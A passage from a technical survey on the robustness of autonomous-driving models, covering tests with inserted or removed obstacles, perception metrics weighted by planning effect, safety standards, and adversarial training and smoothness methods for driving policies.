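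The tests covered four vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which use a video-generation model in place of the vision-language model. The table gives the edit effect at 2 seconds, in percentage points:

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
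| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The best result was from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian in the NVIDIA scenes, where 62% of the plans were still unsafe. The Alpamayo results on NAVSIM are harder to interpret because the models received images from fewer cameras, and at longer intervals, than in training. The other four models were trained on NAVSIM data, so unfamiliar cameras cannot explain their weak reactions. When these four failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the speed at contact by less than 2 km/h.

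The invariance rate measures how often a model hardly reacts, as the share of scenes in which the two plans differ by less than a chosen average distance. With a crossing pedestrian, 34.9% of AutoVLA's pairs of plans differed by less than 5 cm on average, about the effect of braking at 0.02 m/s² for four seconds. The invariance rate doesn't measure whether a larger change made the plan safer, so it should be read alongside the edit effect.

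ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM may have treated the inserted objects as image errors, but that can't be the main reason for their unsafe plans, because they also planned unsafely when the images were unaltered. Theodoridis and colleagues used 308 real scenes in which a nearly stationary vehicle was 5 to 15 m ahead, and changed only the speed that the model received. The three models produced no safe plans when the collision was a second or less away. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough.

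The Alpamayo models often recognised inserted pedestrians. In the great majority of the NVIDIA scenes with an inserted pedestrian, their written explanations called for slowing or stopping, but most of the plans did not brake hard enough. Replacing the explanation with an instruction to stop immediately raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of its plans still led to a collision. The same replacement changed Alpamayo 2's share by at most 2.6 percentage points. Recognition was also a problem with inserted cars, which the two models described as stationary in only 33% and 24% of cases.

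ReCogDrive's reactions to stationary cars did not improve with its benchmark score. Over its three training stages, its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its edit effect for stationary cars, measured at speeds below 20 km/h, fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points. The first two stages also used different output heads, so the training data may not explain the whole fall.

These tests are open-loop, so they can't show whether a car would brake harder with each new plan and still stop. But the plans cover four seconds, long enough to include a full stop, and most of them continued through the obstacle. This is strong evidence that the policies often fail to react to the obstacle, although it does not give a crash rate.

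### Teaching a model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to teach ReCogDrive to react, starting from the version trained only to imitate human drivers. Reinforcement learning was unpromising because it can strengthen only behaviour the model already produces. When the model made 32 attempts at each of 300 hazardous scenes, training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

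They therefore constructed the correct plans themselves. Each plan follows the recorded path and brakes at the constant rate needed to stop the car 1 m before the object, capped at 8 m/s². In each training pass, a third of the examples contained an object in the path, a third contained the same objects beside the path, and a third were unaltered. The examples with objects beside the path kept the model from learning to brake whenever an object was inserted. The training changed only the output head and took 276 steps.

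| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edit effect, inserted pedestrians and cars | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Edit effect, inserted animals | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| NAVSIM score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The training included no animals, so the improvement extends beyond the objects the model learned from. The results for real vehicles also show that it learned more than how to detect edited pixels. On unaltered scenes, the new version planned at least 20% less distance than the old one in only 0.9% of cases, so its gains did not come from braking everywhere.

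The remaining failures are serious, since 46% of plans for real stationary vehicles were unsafe. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because the average includes cases only half a second from a collision. Nobody has yet shown that the improvement carries over to closed-loop driving or to other models.

### Removing pedestrians and adding other hazards

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made the opposite edit, removing a real pedestrian from the image and filling in the background. They then compared the plans of six policies with and without the pedestrian. The removal was not perfect, as an independent detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited images.

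In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian in the image would have come within 1 m of that person. Only 15 of these cases (1.9%) counted as avoidance, meaning that showing the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least 0.5 m on average and increased the average clearance by at least 0.5 m. These thresholds are low, since braking at only about 0.5 m/s² would shift a 2.5-second plan by that much on average.

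Most of these cases used an artificial speed of 4 or 8 m/s, although the recorded car was usually standing still. Policies that receive several frames therefore got contradictory information. But the result was similar at the recorded speeds, with one genuine avoidance in 53 cases.

The second edit darkened the image to resemble night. Removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening did. Slowing down in the dark can be sensible, so Yang and colleagues are too strict in treating lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan. But three of the six policies showed dangerous brittleness by planning to drive faster in the darkened scenes, one of them by 37%.

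The comparison also reveals policies that avoid collisions without reacting to the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive's plans covered only half the distance that the human drivers did, so they seldom reached the pedestrian. At 8 m/s, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 9.2% with the pedestrian removed. Making it drive at a normal speed could expose its failure to react.

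In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hazards by using an image-editing model to add 21 kinds, including collapsed road surfaces and blocked lanes, to real scenes. On 3,181 edited scenes, each of the seven planners entered the hazard area in more than 78% of cases. A larger change of plan was not reliably safer. AutoVLA's plans moved by 1.97 m on average and entered the hazard area in 81.9% of cases, while ST-P3's moved by 1.57 m and entered it in 78.1%.

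Luo and colleagues do not report how often the original plans would have entered the same areas, so their results don't show how much the planners' reactions helped. The editing model may also have changed parts of the image other than the hazard. Reviewers checked 168 edited scenes by hand and rejected five. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain failure rates above three-quarters.

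### Why low sensitivity is not evidence of safety

Yang and colleagues test whether plans stay the same for pedestrians who require no reaction. A policy that never reacts to pedestrians would get a perfect score on this test, so they also measure whether seeing a pedestrian makes the plan safer.

The conflict between stability and correct reactions follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the correct output changes by R between two inputs, while the model's output can change by at most B. If B is smaller than R, the model must be wrong on at least one of them by at least

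(R − B)/2

In the running example, the correct risk rises from 0.19 at a measured gap of 22 m to 0.87 at 21 m, so R is 0.68. A predictor whose output can change by at most 0.10 over this metre must be wrong by at least 0.29 at one end or the other, however it is trained.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the same problem for image classifiers. Each image has a smallest change that alters its correct label. A defence that holds the output constant over larger changes than this makes the classifier give some wrong answers. If the defence covers only smaller changes, the classifier can still respond wrongly to larger ones that do not affect the label, such as a slight shift of the whole picture.

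Their most striking example is a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, it was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the correct original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 40% of its range. One of the researchers then altered 50 images by hand, within this limit, to turn them into different digits. The classifier agreed with human judges on only 12% of the altered images.

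Choosing a smaller limit did not fully solve the problem, because even classifiers trained to resist small changes did worse on the altered digits than an undefended one. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but not enough to match the undefended classifier. The experiments used only small, simple images, so they don't show how large the effect would be in driving.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always agrees with the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task. This is a serious obstacle for camera images. For gap and speed, however, a tester can use mechanics to work out which changes matter, and so set a tight limit on changes in the output at 40 m and a looser one near 21.56 m.

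When He and colleagues degraded the camera image instead of removing it, the plans again stayed stable while safety fell. Removing most of the fine detail raised the open-loop path error by only 2.6%, but it reduced the closed-loop safety score by 31.5% and raised the collision rate from 76.6% to 85.0%. Removing this detail did more harm than removing the whole image.

Some of the results are hard to explain. Rearranging blocks of the encoded image raised the safety score by 8%, which He and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving. Removing half of the encoded image by one method did more harm than removing 90%. Because the study tested a single weak model, differences of this size are weak evidence of how driving models use vision in general.

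### Weighting perception errors by their effect on the plan

If perception and planning are separate programs, a tester can measure whether a perception error affects the plan. Failing to detect a parked car behind a wall may not matter, but failing to detect one in the lane can cause a crash. Ordinary detection scores can weight these errors equally.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network to predict where a human driver would take the car over the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and add up the differences between the predicted positions:

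PKL = Σ D_KL(P ‖ Q), over all future times, where D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

The planner-based measure compares P, the probability of each position given the true objects, with Q, its probability given the detected ones. It is zero if the two predictions are identical. In a survey, participants judged which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where this measure and a standard detection score disagreed. Of their answers, 79% agreed with the planner-based measure. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, so the figure is only a rough indication.

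The measure does not distinguish dangerous changes from cautious ones. Suppose the network gives "brake" a probability of 0.9 and "continue" 0.1 when its observation includes an obstacle, and the reverse when it does not. Missing a real obstacle and detecting one that does not exist then both give a difference of 1.76, although the first error could cause a crash at 15 m/s and the second causes unnecessary braking.

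The result also depends on the planner. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that a network without a route may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at a junction. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) notes that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. The tests with inserted obstacles reveal a more serious risk. If a planner hardly reacts to pedestrians, failing to detect one hardly changes its plan, so the measure scores the error as harmless.

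Comparing each decision with what the true scene requires shows whether a change in the decision is for better or worse. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, made this comparison for detectors that can process an image at low or high resolution, and calculated how much the higher resolution reduced the error in the resulting decision. In one scene, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but it mistakenly placed the bus in the car's path, and the car braked hard for no reason.

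Across Cong and Luong's tests, 34% to 62% of the switches to high resolution that affected the decision error made it worse. On the nuScenes recordings, measures of detection quality and decision quality moved in opposite directions in 25% to 51% of the frames where both changed. In one test, the decision error changed in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Cong and Luong assess one decision at a time, so they do not measure whether the next frame would correct a mistake.

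A car can also estimate the effect of a perception error while driving. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the scene that the car perceives with plausible alternatives. For example, if the radar detects an obstacle that the camera misses, the alternative scene contains the obstacle. They then calculate

relative risk = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

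A is the danger of the car's current plan in the perceived scene, B is the plan's danger in the alternative scene, and θ is a threshold. The relative risk is high if the obstacle is in the lane but low if it is behind a barrier, in which case the car can continue despite the sensor fault. On 100 simulated perception failures, the method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, was twice that of the best competing method.

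This method works only if the car notices the fault and includes the true scene among its alternatives. If both radar and camera miss the obstacle, the car may do neither. Antonante and colleagues used Trajectron++ to forecast other vehicles' movements. Gibson and colleagues found that errors in the latest position and speed pass almost directly into that model's forecasts, so the risk estimate could itself be too sensitive.

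### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN's main regulations on automated driving and emergency braking require developers to control the risk from wrong responses, but they set no numerical limit on sensitivity. Some of the UN regulations do set performance requirements for the car.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, typically when something like a camera system works as designed but brakes for a shadow. Under the standard, developers must identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, evaluate the risk, improve the system and test it again. They must also look for unanticipated dangerous situations. Developers choose the criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them.

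ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar principles to machine-learned components. Developers who follow it turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its training data, test the model against them, and monitor it after release. Robustness to input changes can be one of these requirements, but the developer has to specify the changes and the acceptable response.

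UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, does contain numerical limits on performance. In its original form, it requires the car to avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second, provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. This is the stopping calculation of the running example, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At 15 m/s, the threshold is 1.6 seconds, or a gap of 24 m. A model could meet this requirement and still produce risk scores that jump at 40 m, as long as the car avoided the collision.

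UN Regulation 152, on emergency braking in cars and vans, also requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid false alarms, where it brakes though no collision is imminent. This requirement can expose a brittle model if a false alarm occurs in a test, but it does not limit how much the model's output may change for a given change in the input. A developer who wants such a limit has to derive it from the sensor errors and the car's stopping distance, as in the three cases above.

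## Training a model to respond less sharply

After deriving a limit on how much the output may change, a developer has to train the model to stay within it. Some methods train the model on harmful perturbations, and others restrict how sharply its output can change with its input. Both can also suppress correct reactions, because the same change in a sensor reading can come from a measurement error or from a real change in the scene.

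### An adversary that alters only the observation

The standard formal description of the problem is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the policy π sees the state s and chooses an action a, and the next state depends only on s and a. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν, which replaces s with an altered observation ν(s) from a perturbation set B(s). The policy acts on what it sees, but the world responds to the true state:

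a ~ π(· | ν(s)), s_next ~ P(· | s, a)

Suppose the true gap in the running example is 22 m and the adversary, which may shift the reading by up to 0.5 m, changes it to 22.5 m. A policy that brakes just hard enough for the measured gap then brakes at 7.5 m/s² instead of the 7.76 m/s² needed to stop in time. If it keeps braking at that rate, the car hits the obstacle at 2.7 m/s.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy without memory is at least as good as any other from every starting state. With an adversary, such a policy may not exist. Suppose a car starts either behind an obstacle, where it should brake, or on an empty road, where it should continue, and the adversary can make each scene look like the other. Behind the obstacle, the adversary shows whichever scene makes the policy less likely to brake, and on the empty road it shows whichever makes braking more likely. The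 car is therefore at least as likely to brake on the empty road as behind the obstacle, so no policy is best from both starting states.

The policy therefore gains nothing from making p and q different. Raising both helps when the car starts behind the obstacle but hurts when it starts on the empty road. Always braking is therefore best from the first start and never braking is best from the second, so no memoryless policy is best from both. A developer can still choose a compromise by deciding how much each error matters. Memory can also help, because a car that saw the obstacle clearly a moment ago has evidence that the current observation is wrong.

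Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the harm that the adversary can do:

loss of total reward ≤ 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · D

R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, γ is the discount factor, and D is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 × R × D. Total rewards can't differ by more than 200 × R anyway, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. It justifies reducing D but is little help in judging how safe a typical policy is.

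The training method adds a penalty on the difference between the policy's outputs at the true and the altered observation. For a policy that outputs one command with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

½ Σ max ((μ(x′) − μ(s))/σ)²

The sum runs over the states visited in training, and the maximum is taken over all altered observations x′ in B(s). For each state, training searches for the observation that changes the command most, then adjusts the network to reduce this change while still earning reward. The search needs random noise to start because the gradient of the penalty is zero at the true observation.

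Suppose σ is 0.5 m/s² and the car is 30 m from the obstacle. A shift of 0.5 m changes the correct braking by about 0.11 m/s², which adds a penalty of 0.03. A brittle drop of 2 m/s² adds a penalty of 8. But if the car can pass the obstacle on either side, the correct switch from left to right at 40 m also changes the command by 2 m/s² and adds the same penalty, because the penalty does not account for whether a change is justified.

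The tests used simulated robots and video games. For a humanoid robot, the strongest attack reduced the reward of an ordinary policy from 5,271 to 884, but it reduced the reward of a policy trained with the penalty only from 6,624 to 6,074. The penalty helped less for a one-legged hopping robot, whose reward still fell from 3,523 to 1,403 after training with it.

Simply training on attacked observations failed badly. The hopping robot earned at most 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack used in this training was flawed, because it searched for observations that the policy rated as bad situations rather than ones that led to bad actions. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against that version of adversarial training than against the general idea.

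### Adversarial training for a left turn

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy against an adversary that plans several steps ahead. The policy, IGCARL, controls a car's acceleration in a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. It observes the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles.

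The adversary is also a learned policy, and it earns a reward only when the car crashes. Many earlier adversaries were designed to reduce the driving policy's total reward, which they could also do by making the car drive slowly. At each step, the adversary chooses a target acceleration for the car. A gradient search then looks for a change to the observation, no larger than ε in any value, that brings the driving policy's output as close as possible to that target.

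The driving policy learns to earn reward despite these attacks, subject to two constraints. Its accelerations for the true and the altered observation must stay close, and its actions on unaltered observations must have a low collision risk according to the adversary's estimate. The second constraint is meant to preserve normal driving. Training increases the weight of each constraint while the policy violates it.

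The table gives collision rates. SAC-Lag adds a safety constraint to SAC but trains without an adversary, and DARRL is the earlier defence that Xiong and Chang also tested.

| Limit ε | PPO | SAC | SAC-Lag | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 58.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.03 | 96.5% | 64.6% | 83.3% | 42.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 31.8% | 12.8% |

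IGCARL crashes least under the two stronger attacks, and its average speed without an attack is only 4% below PPO's. At the smallest limit, it does no better than ordinary SAC. The paper's main reported gain, at least 27.9%, is relative. At ε = 0.05, it is a rise in success rate from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points.

IGCARL and DARRL both crashed less often at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is suspicious. Every change allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so the worst case for a given policy can't improve. Either the two rows come from separately trained policies, or the adversary at 0.05 missed attacks that would have worked. If it missed attacks, IGCARL's true worst-case collision rate at 0.05 is at least 25.5%.

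The limits are also hard to relate to sensor errors, because Fan and colleagues do not express them in metres. If the policy receives distances as fractions of a 200 m sensing range, a limit of 0.05 corresponds to an error of 10 m, 20 times the half-metre error in the running example.

They also measured how much the policy's action changed. In a search around five observations, perturbations of size up to 0.1 changed IGCARL's action by less than 0.1. At other observations, random perturbations of half that size changed it by up to 0.15, so the five observations did not include the points where the policy is most sensitive. DARRL's action occasionally changed by more than 0.2. If these figures are in m/s², a passenger would hardly notice the changes. If they are fractions of the maximum acceleration, a change of 0.15 is 1.1 m/s².

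TD3, another standard method, had the smallest action changes of the comparison policies in the five-observation search, but it crashed in 76.5% of runs at ε = 0.05. Fan and colleagues correctly conclude that local smoothness does not guarantee safety under attack. However, TD3 also crashed in 22.3% of runs without any attack, so its policy was already poor.

### Attacks at the most dangerous moments

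Continuous attacks can distort training because the policy rarely experiences normal driving. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the adversary to five attacks in a run of up to 30 steps. Their method, CARRL, uses the same kind of left turn. The adversary must learn both when to attack and which acceleration to induce, so it concentrates its attacks where a wrong command is most likely to cause a crash.

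Few steps are attacked under this budget, so the driving policy could learn too little from them. CARRL stores these steps separately and draws half of each training batch from them. A further constraint, applied only to the attacked steps, limits how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the true and altered observations.

| Limit ε, at most five attacks | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
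|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 38.7% |

Five altered observations were enough to make PPO crash in most runs. CARRL's collision rate stayed below 5% up to ε = 0.05 but rose almost ninefold at 0.07. A low collision rate at one perturbation limit is therefore little evidence that the rate will stay low at a slightly larger one.

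CARRL also drives more slowly than PPO. Without an attack, it averaged 10.98 m/s and PPO averaged 12.97 m/s. With the running example's delay and braking, a car at the lower speed can stop in 13 m instead of 17 m, which makes many errors harmless. But speed does not explain the whole difference. At ε = 0.07, SAC-Lag and CARRL drove at similar average speeds (11.4 and 11.3 m/s), but SAC-Lag crashed in 61.3% of runs and CARRL in 38.7%. Restricting PPO to CARRL's speed would show how much of the gain is possible without training against an adversary.

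The comparison policies are less reliable baselines than they appear in the tables. DARRL crashed in 18.3% of undisturbed runs here but in only 1.5% in the IGCARL study, although both studies used a left turn with the same traffic density. Wei and colleagues did not include IGCARL in their comparison, so it is unclear which of the two newer methods is safer.

### Adversarial training for end-to-end models

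Attacking a policy during training takes much less computation when the policy receives a few distances and speeds than when it uses camera images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to train complete end-to-end models with such attacks in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024). They fine-tuned UniAD and VAD, which produce intermediate outputs such as tracked objects and a map before planning a path.

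For UniAD, the method adds noise at five points, including the camera images and the connections between modules. A search finds the noise that most increases the combined error of all modules, and the model then learns to reduce that error. Every 100 batches, the method adjusts the weight of each module's error so that no single module dominates training. UniAD needed three passes through the data, each of which took a day.

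The table shows the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, and PGD is a gradient search that limits the change to each value.

| Test | UniAD before | UniAD after | VAD before | VAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.08 m | 1.28 m | 0.73 m | 1.08 m |
| PGD | 2.43 m | 1.72 m | 0.93 m | 0.89 m |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 m | 1.78 m | 1.35 m | 1.24 m |

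For UniAD, the training reduced the error under AutoAttack by 0.77 m but raised the error without an attack by 0.20 m, so it would lower the average error only if an attacker altered more than about a fifth of the scenes. For VAD, the error fell by 0.11 m under AutoAttack and rose by 0.35 m without an attack, so the attacker would have to alter more than about three-quarters of the scenes. On ordinary roads, where attacks are rare, both models would follow the recorded paths less closely than before. The trained VAD had a smaller error under PGD than with no attack, so PGD was far from the worst case.

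Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran the models in closed loop in CARLA, with one noise pattern added to all images. UniAD's driving score fell from 39.4 to 37.9 under attack, and the trained version scored 38.9 under attack. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. The results table lists the trained VAD's score under attack as 35.4, but the text lists it as 26.9, so the training recovered either most of the loss or hardly any of it. The paper doesn't report the trained models' scores without the attack, so whether the training worsens normal closed-loop driving is unknown.

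### Perturbations outside the training set

Adversarial training teaches a policy to resist the attacks it encounters in training, which may differ from the disturbances on the road. Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing CARRL with a version trained against continuous attacks, without the limit of five. CARRL had about 27% fewer collisions, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. More runs must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn. In traffic, a car that hesitates in a junction may create a different danger.

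IGCARL and CARRL also outperformed the other policies when the traffic density changed. However, both studies tested only left turns, so these results do not show whether the policies would resist attacks on a motorway or near pedestrians.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Xiong and Chang found DARRL more vulnerable than PPO to optimised noise, and Fu and colleagues found that training on blurred images helped mainly with other kinds of blur.

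The module-wise training transferred somewhat better, reducing the average path error by 0.15 m across six natural corruptions, including snow, frost and low contrast. But UniAD's error on clear images rose by 0.20 m, so a car that drives mainly in clear weather would still have a larger path error on average.

A limit on a network's slope restricts how much its output can change under any perturbation up to a given size, including perturbations that attacks during training did not find. Developers can build this limit into the network or use a training penalty to encourage smoothness.

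### Networks with a built-in slope limit

The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network can grow quickly with depth. If each of ten layers can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.5, the whole network could enlarge it by a factor of about 58. A Lipschitz network prevents this through its structure.

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, use a design in which every unit performs the same calculation:

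output = Σ wᵢ × (the i-th largest value of |x + b|), with wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1)

Here x contains the inputs to the unit, b contains learned offsets, and ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose no input changes by more than r. Adding the offsets does not affect these changes, and taking absolute values cannot enlarge them. After sorting, the i-th largest value still changes by at most r. The weights are positive and sum to at most 1, so the output also changes by at most r. The same holds for every later layer, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

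With this constant, the choice can switch only if some input changes by at least half the decision margin. For scores of 3.00 and 2.90, half the margin is 0.05.

The same guarantee can also prevent a necessary reaction. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes might differ from the background by at most 8/255 in any pixel value, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her presence can then change each score by at most 0.031 and the margin between two scores by at most 0.063. If the network scores "continue" 0.10 above "brake" on the empty road, her presence cannot make it switch to braking.

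Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary network on the task, then train the Lipschitz network to copy its decisions while widening the decision margin. Wider margins protect correct decisions against noise, but they also make it harder to distinguish similar images that require different actions. The method applies to choices among separate actions, and Nie and colleagues tested it on simple control tasks and video games. They argue that smoothness penalties can reduce performance by restricting what a network can represent. A built-in limit also restricts the network, and training cannot exceed it even where a sharp response would earn more reward.

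### Penalties for uneven control

Smoothness penalties add a term to the training loss without changing the network's structure. Some compare the actions for nearby states, and others compare actions at successive times. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, describe how the definition of "nearby" has changed. An early method, CAPS, adds random noise of a fixed size to the state and penalises the resulting change in the action. A later one, L2C2, scales the neighbourhood to the distance between the current state and the next. Both methods create artificial states, some of which may never occur.

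Kwak and Hwang instead treat states as similar if they can follow from the same previous state. Their method, ASAP, adds a second output to the network that predicts the next action from the preceding state. The penalty is the squared difference between this prediction and the action that the policy then chooses:

spatial penalty = (π(s_t) − predicted action from s_{t−1})²

The penalty discourages the policy from following sensor noise that makes the state slightly different from what the network predicted from the previous state. It can also weaken braking for a pedestrian who suddenly steps out, because she too makes the state differ from the prediction. Suppose she appears 22 m ahead, the correct braking is 7.76 m/s², and the predicted action was no braking. If training minimises the squared braking error plus 0.1 times the penalty, the sum is lowest when braking is 7.76/1.1, or 7.05 m/s².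 A large enough penalty for crashes can outweigh this effect, but only if training includes enough sudden hazards. The method's theory assumes that states following from the same state lie close together, an assumption this scene violates.

ASAP also penalises uneven changes over time:

temporal penalty = ((second change − first change) / (tanh(first change + second change) + ε))²

The first and second changes are the changes in the command over two successive time steps. The tanh function has values between −1 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If braking rises steadily from 1 to 2 to 3 m/s², the numerator is zero, so there is no penalty. If it goes from 1 to 3 and back to 1, the denominator is almost zero, so the penalty is very large. A single jump from 0 to 8 m/s² gives a penalty of about 64. This suits driving better than penalising every change equally,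 because emergency braking is penalised less than rapid switching.

In six simulated control tasks, ASAP reduced the measure of rapid action changes by an average of 43% compared with ordinary PPO. It achieved the highest reward of the five methods in three tasks. For the hopping robot, the reward fell from 2,902 to 2,691, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to excessive smoothing where the robot has to react quickly. The rewards varied by about 1,000 between runs, so the drop could also be due to chance. On a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, the average position error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

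These results show that smoother commands can improve precise movements, but none of the tasks involved traffic. In driving, measuring smoothness cannot reliably replace a safety test, because the steering was also smooth in the failed runs with mud on the camera.

### The cost of too much smoothing

A slope limit that is too strict causes a missing reaction even if the model is correct elsewhere. In the running example, the correct braking is 3.46 m/s² at a gap of 40 m. Suppose the policy matches this value, but its braking may rise by only 0.2 m/s² for each metre by which the gap is shorter. If the car first sees the obstacle at 22 m, the policy brakes at no more than

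3.46 + 0.2 × 18 = 7.06 m/s²

The car needs 7.76 m/s². If it holds the lower rate, it hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s.

Later frames can correct some of this error. If the braking command keeps rising by 0.2 m/s² per metre as the car approaches, up to the maximum of 8 m/s², the car stops with about 17 cm to spare. This leaves almost no room for a measurement error or a slightly wet road.

The developer can also choose to have the error at long distances instead of short ones. A policy that brakes at 4.16 m/s² at 40 m can reach 7.76 m/s² at 22 m without exceeding the slope limit. It brakes harder than necessary at 40 m, which makes the trip slower and less comfortable but avoids the collision. CARRL's lower speed may be a similar compromise, although its training did not impose this kind of slope limit.

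Raising the limit everywhere is a poor solution. The correct slope is about 0.54 m/s² per metre at 22 m but only 0.11 at 40 m, so a single limit high enough for the correct response at 22 m would also allow a response at 40 m about five times as steep as the correct one.

### Limits that depend on direction

A single limit also applies equally to all outputs, although a car may need to change its braking sharply while keeping its steering steady. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* by He and Nakamura (2026) addresses this problem for walking robots. With a single limit on the slope of the whole policy, 2.0 was close to the lowest limit that worked, and reducing it further made the robot unstable.

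One method replaces the single limit on how strongly a policy may respond to changes in its observations with a matrix that sets different limits in different directions. The developer specifies how firmly a part of the robot, such as its hand, may resist a push in each direction. The method converts these specifications into limits on the policy's response to changes in the joint positions, and training penalises the policy only when it exceeds them.

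On a real robot, the new policy halved the time a hand took to settle after a falling 2.5 kg weight jerked it, from 2.4 to 1.2 seconds. In simulated walking, rapid changes in the commands decreased by about a quarter compared with a policy without a slope limit, but rapid changes in joint speed increased by 10% to 21%. Smoother commands do not always produce smoother motion, so a driving test should measure the car's acceleration as well as the commands.

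The limits were also not strict, because a training penalty makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. In a simulated test, the hand's measured stiffness was about 400 newtons per metre, although the developer had set a maximum of 200.

For a car, such a matrix could set one limit for braking and another for steering. It would also have to change with the gap and speed, because the correct slope of the braking command varies fivefold between gaps of 40 m and 22 m. The method of He and Nakamura cannot yet change its stiffness limits while the robot is running.

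Where a reference calculation is available, a developer can avoid choosing a slope limit by penalising only the excess response, which is the model's change in output minus the correct change:

penalty = max (excess response)²

The maximum covers all altered observations in the perturbation set. When the measured gap shrinks from 22 m to 21.5 m, a predictor that correctly raises its risk estimate by 0.36 incurs no penalty, while one that keeps its estimate constant incurs a penalty of 0.13. By contrast, the stability penalties in SECURE's fine-tuning favour a constant accident score even when the correct risk changes.

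This penalty compares only changes, so training also needs the ordinary loss to make the outputs correct. The penalty works for gap and speed, where developers can calculate the reference from mechanics, but not for camera images. For images, they can combine a smoothness penalty for changes that should not matter with edited scenes that require a different plan, like the scenes with inserted obstacles used to train ReCogDrive to brake.

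## Guarding the model while it drives, and proving limits on its response

Engineers can also protect a trained model without changing it. They can process the sensor readings before the model receives them, check its commands before the car carries them out, and slow the car when the model seems unreliable. Mathematical proofs establish how much error some of these protections can tolerate.

### Smoothing, fusing and cleaning the input

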